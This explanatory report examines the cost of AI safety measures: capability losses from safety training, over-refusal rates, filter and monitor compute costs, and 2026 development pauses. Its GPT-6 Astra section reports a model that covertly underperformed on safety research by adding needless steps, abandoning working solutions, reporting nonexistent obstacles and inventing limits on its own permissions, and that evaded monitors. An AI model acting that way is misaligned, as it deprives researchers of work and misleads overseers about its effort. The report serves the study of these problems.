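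In the study by Ren and colleagues, more capable chat models were markedly more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The study describes the correlations for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI as low, although they are not small, because nobody could use those tests to pass off greater capability as greater safety. If the sycophancy pattern held, a developer who measured the tax with a truthfulness test could find that more capable models become safer without extra work, while one who measured sycophancy could find that making them safe gets harder. The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, so it is better evidence about how tests can mislead than about current models.

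Safetywashing also concerns who deserves credit, which is separate from whether people are safer. A hospital would welcome a model that gets fewer doses wrong, whether the improvement came from a safety team or from a larger computer. The source of the improvement matters to a funder who wants to pay for work that the market would not produce on its own, and to a government that wants to know whether a company has sacrificed anything for safety.

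### What the disagreement depends on

Better measurements would settle some of the dispute, such as the size of the gap between a safeguarded model and a helpful one. The rest depends on questions about markets, governments and future AI:

- Can a competitor sell the less safe version? If the law and customers both allow it, the race argument applies. If a regulator keeps that version off the market, as the FAA does with uncertified aircraft, the engineers' view becomes an accurate description.
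- Do the people who choose the model also suffer when it fails? Customers will pay to avoid a rude or unreliable assistant, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a virus that somebody else makes.
- Will methods that improve today's models also prevent serious failures in more capable ones? *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* argues that people can learn the true size of the tax only in retrospect, and perhaps not even then. A precaution against a failure with a 1% chance may have been the right decision even if the failure never happens.
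- Does the danger come mainly from AI that disobeys, or from the power that AI gives to whoever controls it? Cheap alignment is good news in the first case. In the second, it may bring the danger closer.
- Would companies accept a cost if their rivals had to bear it too? A tax that would ruin one careful company might be quite affordable for an industry in which everyone pays it.

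## Whether safety training makes models less able

Safety training can make a model less able, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the training method. Results in published experiments range from a loss of about 31 points on reasoning tests to a small gain. Some of the best-known losses came from training models to follow instructions, which is different from training them to avoid harm.

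### What InstructGPT lost

OpenAI published the first well-known measurement in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by training it first on answers that people had written and then with RLHF. They gave the old and new models the same public language tests, with a few worked examples in each prompt. The table shows scores out of 100 for the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

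| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether a passage supports a conclusion (RTE) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

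Ordinary RLHF lowered the model's translation score by a third. To reverse this, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model to predict text from GPT-3's original training data while it learned from human preferences. This recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. The people who rated the answers liked this model about as much as the one trained with ordinary RLHF.

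The researchers also tried a simpler fix on their smallest model. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and they raised this penalty to 100 times its usual strength. The scores still did not recover, and the model learned less of what people wanted. To recover the scores, the model had to keep training on its original task.

The repair worked less well when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the RLHF model scored 13.1 and the repaired model scored 15.2. A version trained only on the written answers scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the loss.

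Mixing in the old data roughly doubled the time that reinforcement learning took, so OpenAI reduced the performance tax partly by spending more on development. Training the repaired model still took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Leike's estimate of 5 to 20% was for the whole cost of development.

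InstructGPT is weak evidence about safety training, however, because most of its alignment tax came from learning to follow instructions. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness even when a request was harmful, and the finished model gave tips on shoplifting when asked.

### Whether larger models escape the tax

A month later, Anthropic published an experiment that did include training against harm. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), some workers asked a model for help and others tried to provoke it into harmful answers. The researchers then used the workers' choices for RLHF on models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters.

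Bai and colleagues found that training on human feedback made small models considerably worse across a range of language tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well when it did. Large models that the researchers had already trained on Python code also became better at programming, although the human feedback contained almost no code. Bai and colleagues answered "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises a large model's abilities.

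The programming result is less impressive than it looks. Bai and colleagues found that a well-chosen prompt improved the original code model slightly more than RLHF did, so the training may have made existing ability easier to use without adding much. The workers had also talked mainly to 52-billion-parameter models, so their feedback may have suited large models better than small ones. Because the comparison was with a raw model, a gain from helpfulness training could also hide a loss from harmlessness training.

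Bai and colleagues did find a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. The conflict was weaker in larger models. When they gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

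In OpenAI's results, the alignment tax did not disappear as models grew. Before the repair, InstructGPT's translation score fell by 9.7 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 5.5 points at 6 billion and 13.4 points at 175 billion. The largest model also lost the most on both reading tests. OpenAI had not designed the experiment to isolate the effect of size, however, and the training method seems to matter at least as much as size.

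OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows almost no change in exam performance after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. RLHF also greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The exam averages suggest that RLHF did not reduce the model's knowledge overall, but gains in some subjects could have offset losses in others, and a multiple-choice exam does not test how well a model writes or works through a long task.

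### Confidence and variety

Post-training significantly worsened GPT-4's calibration, which its exam average does not measure. The base model was highly calibrated when OpenAI compared the probability it gave each multiple-choice option with how often that option was correct.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) links models' poor calibration to the way developers score them, so safety training may not be to blame. Most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. The conversation format adds to the problem, because models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. RLHF can also lead a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user.

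Poor calibration can make a system less safe even if the model answers as many questions correctly as before. Suppose the hospital asks doctors to take extra care over the discharge letters in which the model is least sure of a dose. This helps only if the model tends to be less sure of wrong doses than of right ones.

RLHF also tends to make a model's output less varied. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over possible answers. With two answers, entropy ranges from 0 bits when the model always gives the same one to 1 bit when both are equally likely. Ouyang and colleagues measured it on pairs of sentences designed to reveal stereotypes. Average entropy fell from 0.41 bits in GPT-3 to 0.33 after RLHF, and returned to 0.41 when they mixed in pretraining data. On a second set of pairs, it fell from 0.74 to 0.62 and returned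 to 0.74. Mixing in pretraining data, which had also restored reading and translation, therefore restored variety in choices between two sentences. These results don't establish whether it would do the same for longer writing, such as a short story.

Narrower output can also make a model look worse on a test than it is. Bai and colleagues asked models to complete sentences such as "The CEO was a". After RLHF, the models were less than a tenth as likely as before to continue with a word that showed the CEO's sex, so a bias test built on those words measured mostly noise. Similarly, a test that accepts only answers in a strict format may make a change of style look like a loss of ability.

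Programming tasks can test whether RLHF removes useful alternatives, because a developer can generate many programs for a problem and see whether any of them works. If RLHF had removed them, the original model should have caught up as the number of attempts grew. Bai and colleagues tried up to 100 attempts, using the best amount of randomness for each model, and the RLHF model stayed ahead.

### How training for one thing damages another

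A neural network uses the same weights for many skills. Training it only on refusals can therefore damage its ability to translate French, because none of the new examples reward translation. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it would explain why mixing in text from the original training helped InstructGPT.

The damage depends partly on whether the old and new tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions. During training, a developer computes a gradient, which gives the direction in weight space that increases the error fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way. If g_gen is the gradient for general ability, g_safe the gradient for safety and η the size of the step, then a step of safety training changes the error on general tasks by approximately

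$$-\eta \; g_{\text{gen}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

Suppose a network has only two weights, with g_gen = (1, 0) and g_safe = (−3, 4), and that η is 0.01. The gradients conflict because their dot product, −3, is negative. One step of safety training reduces the safety error by 0.25 but increases the general error by 0.03. If g_safe were (3, 4) instead, the gradients would agree, and one step would reduce both errors.

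Narrowing comes from the way RLHF combines a reward with a penalty for change. If training reached its ideal end point, the probability of an answer would be its original probability multiplied by

$$e^{\,r/\beta}$$

and then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, which Ouyang and colleagues set at 0.02. Take two answers that start out equally likely, and suppose that people prefer the first 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in reward of 0.1. Since e⁵ is about 148, the trained model would give the first answer 99.3% of the time. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the arithmetic shows how a slight preference among human judges can become a near certainty in the model.

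### The angle between safety and ability

Young's theory, in which the tax depends on the angle α between a model's safety and capability directions, also gives the full trade-off between the two. If a developer may move the model a distance B, the largest possible safety gain for a chosen change in capability is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

Here Δ_S is the change in safety and Δ_C is the change in capability. Suppose B is 1, safety points due east, and capability points 120 degrees away from it, partly to the west. A developer who moves the model one unit east gains 1 unit of safety and loses 0.5 units of capability. To avoid that loss, the developer has to move the model at a right angle to the capability direction, which gains 0.87 units of safety. The alignment tax is then either half a unit of capability or 13% of the safety gain.

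| Angle | Change in capability from the largest safety gain | Safety gain if capability stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | +0.50 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| 150° | −0.87 | 0.50 |

Capability falls only when the angle is greater than 90 degrees. At 60 degrees it rises, so the tax is negative. An angle near zero, which Young calls the hard problem, would be hard only if the capability itself were dangerous, because making the model safer would then mean removing that capability.

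The theory also suggests which losses should shrink in larger models. Some directions overlap only because a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. If 100 unrelated capabilities have random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, they add about 0.1 to the tax rate, but only 0.01 in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Other overlaps may come from the tasks themselves. A model needs much of the same knowledge to explain chemistry as to explain how to make a poison, and extra dimensions will not separate the two tasks. Young expects the tax on arithmetic and translation to shrink with size, and the tax on chemistry and persuasive writing to level off above zero.

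InstructGPT's drop in translation performance did not shrink steadily as the models got larger, but they were trained mainly to be helpful, so this is only a weak test of Young's prediction. Young reports no experiments, and the theory covers only small changes to a model. For now, it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating the alignment tax.

### The large loss in reasoning models

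The most striking loss of ability comes from an experiment on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safer replies. In one version, DirectRefusal, every reply contained the same short piece of thinking followed by a refusal. In the other, the replies came from the SafeChain dataset and contained long chains of reasoning.

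The tests of ability were a mathematics competition (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and mathematics problems (MATH500). The model also answered 1,000 new requests, and another model judged the answers for harm.

| Version | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
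| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable and much more likely to give harmful answers. Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated the harmful answers, but average accuracy fell by 31 points, to below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left almost a third of the answers harmful.

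Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models. After SafeChain training, one of them, LIMO32B, scored 8 points lower on the science questions, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Young suggests that reasoning suffers more than other abilities because it shares mechanisms with the decision whether to comply with a request. A simpler explanation for the loss under DirectRefusal is that the model may have learned to think less about everything. Its training examples all showed it thinking briefly and refusing, and it saw them five times with no ordinary problems mixed in. The training took about ten minutes on eight processors, and no company would release a model after such a crude procedure. Some of the harm it prevented was also slight, since one of the "harmful" questions asked for the f-word in Spanish.

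Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off seems unavoidable for the kind of training they studied, in which safety training comes after reasoning training. The size of the loss varied in their results, however. On a third model, SafeChain lowered the score on the science questions by only 1 point. They suspect this is because a closely related model had written the SafeChain replies, so the model needed to change less. But SafeChain also reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

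Results from finished models are more hopeful. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested how easily an attacker could make 32 models misbehave, and the three safest were all reasoning models. This shows that a model can reason and still be among the hardest to misuse, but it doesn't prove that reasoning makes a model safer, because the developers of those three may have put more work into safety.

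### Ways to reduce the loss

Besides mixing in old data, researchers have tried averaging the model from before alignment with the model from after it. They set each weight to a value between its values in the two versions. In 2024, Yong Lin and colleagues compared several remedies for the losses that RLHF caused in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Averaging worked best, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), though a small loss remained. Lin and colleagues also tried averaging in different proportions at each layer. Young's theory predicts that this will help most when the angle between safety and capability varies from layer to layer.

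In 2026, Sun and colleagues tried to remove the conflict between gradients directly with orthogonal gradient projection. They took a small sample of general tasks, calculated the gradients that matter for those tasks, and subtracted from each safety gradient its components along them. In the example with two weights, this changes the safety gradient from (−3, 4) to (0, 4). The general error no longer rises, and each step reduces the safety error by 0.16 instead of 0.25.

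They tested the method on two open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They first trained each model to imitate safe answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the method with averaging on a test of following instructions (IFEval) and a test of resisting harmful requests (StrongReject).

| Version | Qwen: following instructions | Qwen: resisting harmful requests | Llama: following instructions | Llama: resisting harmful requests |
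|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.3 | 44.8 | 67.3 | 56.6 |
| After safety training | 51.9 | 95.5 | 43.3 | 99.9 |
| Averaged with the original | 60.4 | 73.4 | 62.1 | 83.3 |
| Orthogonal projection | 64.0 | 97.1 | 57.7 | 94.5 |

On Qwen, projection recovered nearly all the lost ability to follow instructions and kept the safety gain. Averaging recovered about two thirds of that lost ability but lost over 40% of the safety gain. The result on Llama was less clear, because averaging recovered more of the ability while projection kept more of the safety.

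Projection also failed to protect some other abilities. Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.5 to 72.1 after safety training alone and to 70.6 when projection was added. The method protects only what its sample of general tasks covers. In a shorter version of the training, the loss in factual accuracy mostly remained with a sample chosen for helpfulness but nearly disappeared with one chosen for truthfulness. A developer who left calibration out of the sample would therefore have no reason to expect projection to protect it.

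Projection removes the part of the safety gradient that would affect general ability, even when that part would help. If the safety gradient were (3, 4), part of it would improve general ability, and the method would remove that part too. To avoid an alignment tax, the method gives up some chances of a negative tax, in which safety training improves general ability. Projection also lengthened the first stage of safety training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in general data took 4 hours 5 minutes.

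Other proposals are specific to reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes freezing the weights most important for reasoning before safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

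Developers can also start safety training earlier, during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added millions of artificial documents about AI systems that behave well under pressure, which made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents did so 9% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate only to 31%.

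Most of the improvement remained after ordinary post-training. When both models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the extra documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

With the extra documents, average accuracy on seven general tests fell from 49% to 45%, or to 47% if the researchers added the documents only near the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, but there were larger changes on individual tests. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell from 66% to 55%. Each PIQA question has two options, so guessing would get 50%, and the model lost most of its advantage over guessing. Its ability to follow instructions did not change. The researchers lacked the resources to train each version several times, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Their safety test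 was a quiz, and choosing the good answer in a quiz is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools.

### From small open models to frontier models

These experiments show that safety training can damage other abilities and that the amount of damage depends on the method. They are much weaker evidence of how much a leading company's model loses. Huang and colleagues trained only on 1,000 harmful requests, while a company can mix safety examples with many examples of other tasks and keep adjusting the mixture until the losses shrink. Most academic tests of the tax therefore probably overstate how much a competent company's model loses on ordinary benchmarks.

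Model size is another reason for caution. Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. When Sun and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to imitate safe answers, instruction-following scores fell by 5.4 points at half a billion parameters, 3.3 points at 3 billion and 7.0 points at 7 billion, which is too irregular to extrapolate to a frontier model.

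Tests could also understate the tax. Frontier models work for hours as agents, where a small loss of reliability at each step could matter more than it would on a list of separate questions. An agent that completes each of 50 steps correctly 99% of the time finishes the whole task about 61% of the time. If safety training lowered the rate per step to 98%, the agent would finish only about 36% of the time, although a test of single steps would show a tax of 1 percentage point. Whether safety training does this to frontier agents is an open question, and GPT-4's unchanged exam average does not settle it.

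A company could get a much better answer to whether safety training makes models less able by training the same model twice, with and without the safety examples, and comparing the two versions on long tasks. It would need to keep the version trained without the safety examples strictly isolated.

### GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a different kind of loss in its frontier model GPT-6 Astra. Its researchers had noticed in August that the model did poor work on safety and alignment tasks. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher who was using it to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, until switching to another model.

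OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from IT之家. One version of each task looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading list when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

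Open refusals explained little of the 6-point gap, which was still 5 points after OpenAI excluded them. It fell to 4.7 points when OpenAI also excluded cases in which the model's written reasoning showed an intention to secretly withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only after OpenAI excluded every case in which the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This links the poor work to ethical doubts but does not prove that the doubts caused it, since suspicious-looking tasks may differ in other ways too.

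Caution seems to be part of the explanation. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggested that the model finds such tasks "sketchy" but does not want to refuse openly. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives that the model had not written down.

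The gap was almost zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew during training. In some tests, one of the automatic graders used in training scored secretly reduced help more favourably than either an open refusal or full help. OpenAI also found a set of training examples that made the model more likely to invent restrictions on its own permissions. When the researchers subtracted the effect of those examples from the finished model's weights, the gap disappeared, but they could not say that either the grader or the examples had caused the gap.

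Astra had the ability to do the work, since it did more when the same code had different labels. Its loss is therefore not a tax under the usual formula. For the researcher whose project stalled, the practical effect was the same as if the model had lacked the ability. If training meant to make Astra cautious caused the problem, a full account of what that training does should include this loss.

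This is better called a failure of alignment than an alignment tax. OpenAI wanted the model either to do the work or to say openly that it would not, and Astra did neither. An alignment tax also brings some benefit, such as fewer harmful answers. Here, Astra's behavior mainly slowed safety research and meant that researchers might wrongly conclude that a promising method did not work. Leike had worried more about delay than about a performance tax on AI that does alignment research.

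An ordinary benchmark would probably have missed the problem, because it would have tested Astra on tasks that raised no ethical doubts. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the bad sessions either. The researchers noticed the problem because they used the model every day, and they could measure the gap only because they had two versions of the same task.

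## What safeguards cost in refusals, computing and delay

Safeguards can make a model less useful or more expensive without reducing its ability. Filters sometimes block harmless questions, and monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise serve customers. A company may also delay releasing a finished model until its safeguards are ready. Tests of ability usually don't measure these effects.

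### How researchers count refusals

To measure over-refusal, researchers give a model harmless requests, many chosen because they look harmful, and count how many it refuses. Another model usually identifies the refusals, because reading thousands of replies by hand takes too long. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) used 5,914 harmless prompts from public test sets and counted a refusal only when two judge models from different families agreed. The six models it tested did so well on the older test sets that those sets are now of little use for comparing them.

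Measuring refusals also requires defining them. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives its judge a scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a reply that rejects even safe related requests or scolds the user. A reply scores 2 if it hedges or leaves out key details. A test that counts only outright refusals would record that reply as a success, although the user may not have got what they needed.

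Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. *AOR-Bench* (2026) gave models that understand speech and sound harmless questions that seemed harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%, though all the models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. If one real request in 200 looked this suspicious, a model that refused 48.8% of such requests would refuse about 0.24% of all requests.

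Companies can measure refusals on real conversations instead. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters designed to detect help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude's website, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 50,000 flagged conversations, compared with 380,000 extra refusals at the earlier rate. Cunningham and colleagues measured the newer rate without letting the filters block anything, and some of the flagged requests may really have been harmful.

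### Fable 5's switch to a weaker model

Anthropic used much broader filters for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards lifted for approved users. When Fable 5's filters flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The filters also cover attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic reported that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that some flagged requests were harmless.

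That average hides a large difference between users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist could hardly use it for work, while an accountant might never have noticed the filters. Even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus 4.8 the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. An ordinary over-refusal test might not count this as a refusal, because Opus 4.8 still answers.

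Comparing the same model under two sets of safeguards gives a better measure. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Opus 4.8, a weaker model, took over the cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5.1's filters flagged, so the gap of 5.1 percentage points probably comes mostly from tasks that Opus 4.8 failed. This alignment tax comes from the filters, not from training. Fable 5.1 still beat Anthropic's next-best listed model, Opus 5 (52.3%).

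The filters also made it harder for outsiders to study the model. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Some evaluators withheld their own test questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts for 30 days.

Anthropic had also planned to secretly worsen Fable 5's answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing a leading language model. It switched to an open downgrade the day after launch, following an outcry. The secret version would have resembled GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, except that Anthropic would have caused it deliberately.

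Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an August update had cut switches from Fable 5 to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. In September, Anthropic said that users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from Fable 5.1's hacking filters. Part of that second reduction came from a rule change that lets the model look for software flaws, but not write code to exploit them. Requests about professional life sciences research still go to a weaker model.

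Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This is one founder's account, and there are no public figures for how much business Anthropic lost.

### The computing bill

Filters and monitors increase the computing needed for inference, which means running a trained model. The Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 increased it by 23.7%, more than twice the 10% tax that Jan Leike had thought might be prohibitive. Cunningham and colleagues write that this older system's costs "limited the deployment viability".

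Anthropic's first improvement made the filters more robust but used about 50% more computing than the older ones. Its researchers then ran a light check on every exchange and sent only suspicious ones to a heavier check. They also reused calculations that the main model had already made. Together, these changes cut the filters' computing to less than a fortieth of what the first improvement needed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the resulting overhead as about 1% for traffic to the large model Claude Opus 4.0. That roughly matches the earlier figures: the older filters added 23.7%, half again as much is about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%. The percentage could be higher for a small model, because the same external filter would add proportionally more to a model that uses less computing.

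OpenAI's new monitoring uses far more computing. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers, though the figure varies widely between tasks. OpenAI requires it whenever Astra uses tools, and also for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of inference because the model has to attempt each task before the developer can score the attempt.

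The effect on the total depends on how much inference OpenAI monitors. If it monitors half, total inference rises by

$$0.5 \times 20\% = 10\%$$

If OpenAI monitors a tenth of its inference, the computing used for inference rises by 2%. Total computing rises by a smaller percentage, since a company also uses computing for other work. If inference accounted for 60% of all computing and OpenAI monitored half of it, total computing would rise by 6%. OpenAI has not disclosed the monitored share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but a spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and that customers would not pay for it.

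The 1% and 20% figures are for different kinds of safeguards, so they do not show that Anthropic is twenty times more efficient. Anthropic's filters screen conversations for a narrow range of dangerous content. OpenAI's monitoring examines an agent's tool use and written reasoning, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use much more computing.

### The pauses of 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, adds that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments and had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports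 that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before, and that other research and product work continued.

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not publish a figure. It probably lost less than two weeks of its total computing budget, because it could use some of the computing for other work. It also had to rebuild parts of its research systems, though it would eventually have needed to do some of that work even without a pause.

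Anthropic was the rival best placed to gain. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, it had argued that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. It released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, when Astra was not yet available to the public. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 37.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Fable 5, released before the pause, was already ahead with 42.0%, and two weeks without reinforcement learning cannot explain most of an 18-point lead over an older model. Anthropic may have gained some weeks of sales, but no published figures show customers leaving OpenAI because of the pause.

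Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If only one company keeps such a promise, it takes a risk that its rivals avoid, as in the race argument. A two-week pause is too short to show how large that risk is.

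Anthropic's own delay affected a release, not training. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems or run critical software. The public got a model of the same class about two months later, when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview during that time, though it could charge the selected users more than twice Fable 5's price. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it also moved people from other teams to double the number working on its hacking safeguards.

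Developers can release a model sooner by accepting more refusals. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with very broad biology filters because refining them first would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra, expecting its safeguards at launch to interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. Measuring only refusals or only delay could therefore overstate or understate the burden on a company, since a developer that waits until its filters are precise will have a low refusal rate but a late release.

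### Who should pay for safety research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), uses a mathematical model of one AI company to compare two ways to find more computing for safety research. The company can take computing from customers, who then get less service, or from research on making its models more capable, which slows that research.

The company in Gan's model starts by using 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its total computing doubles every six months. The model covers a "takeoff" of 18 months, from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. Gan assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI if the company takes no extra precautions. That figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also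 tries 25%.

Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later month less dangerous. Gan assumes that half of this learning happens without any dedicated computing, for example because staff study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing, *s*, so the speed of learning compared with the starting speed is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}$$

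A regulator limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value of the service they would otherwise have received during the takeoff. That is worth about two months of average service. Gan also values service by the square root of the computing behind it, so a customer share held constant throughout can fall to

$$(1 - 0.115)^2 \times 45\% \approx 35.2\%$$

The remaining 9.8% goes to safety research, raising its share from 5% to 14.8%. The company then learns roughly 36% faster, according to the first formula. Capability research continues at full speed in each of the plans below.

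| Share of computing for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of the gain in capability, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51.0% |

Starting early helps because knowledge gained at the beginning reduces all the later danger. Customers also give up less, since the company has less computing and weaker models to offer them at that stage. The last plan reduces a starting risk of 25% to about 14%.

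Taking computing from capability research also delays the end of the takeoff, by 0.11 months, or about three days, for each percentage point. Gan assumes that capability research then stops, which frees half the company's computing. If customers can use all of it at once, they lose a lot of service with each day of delay, so it is better for them to give up some service earlier. If they cannot use it, they lose less from delay, and capability research should give up some computing too. In Gan's baseline, the better choice changes when customers would receive 63.5% of the computing after the takeoff.

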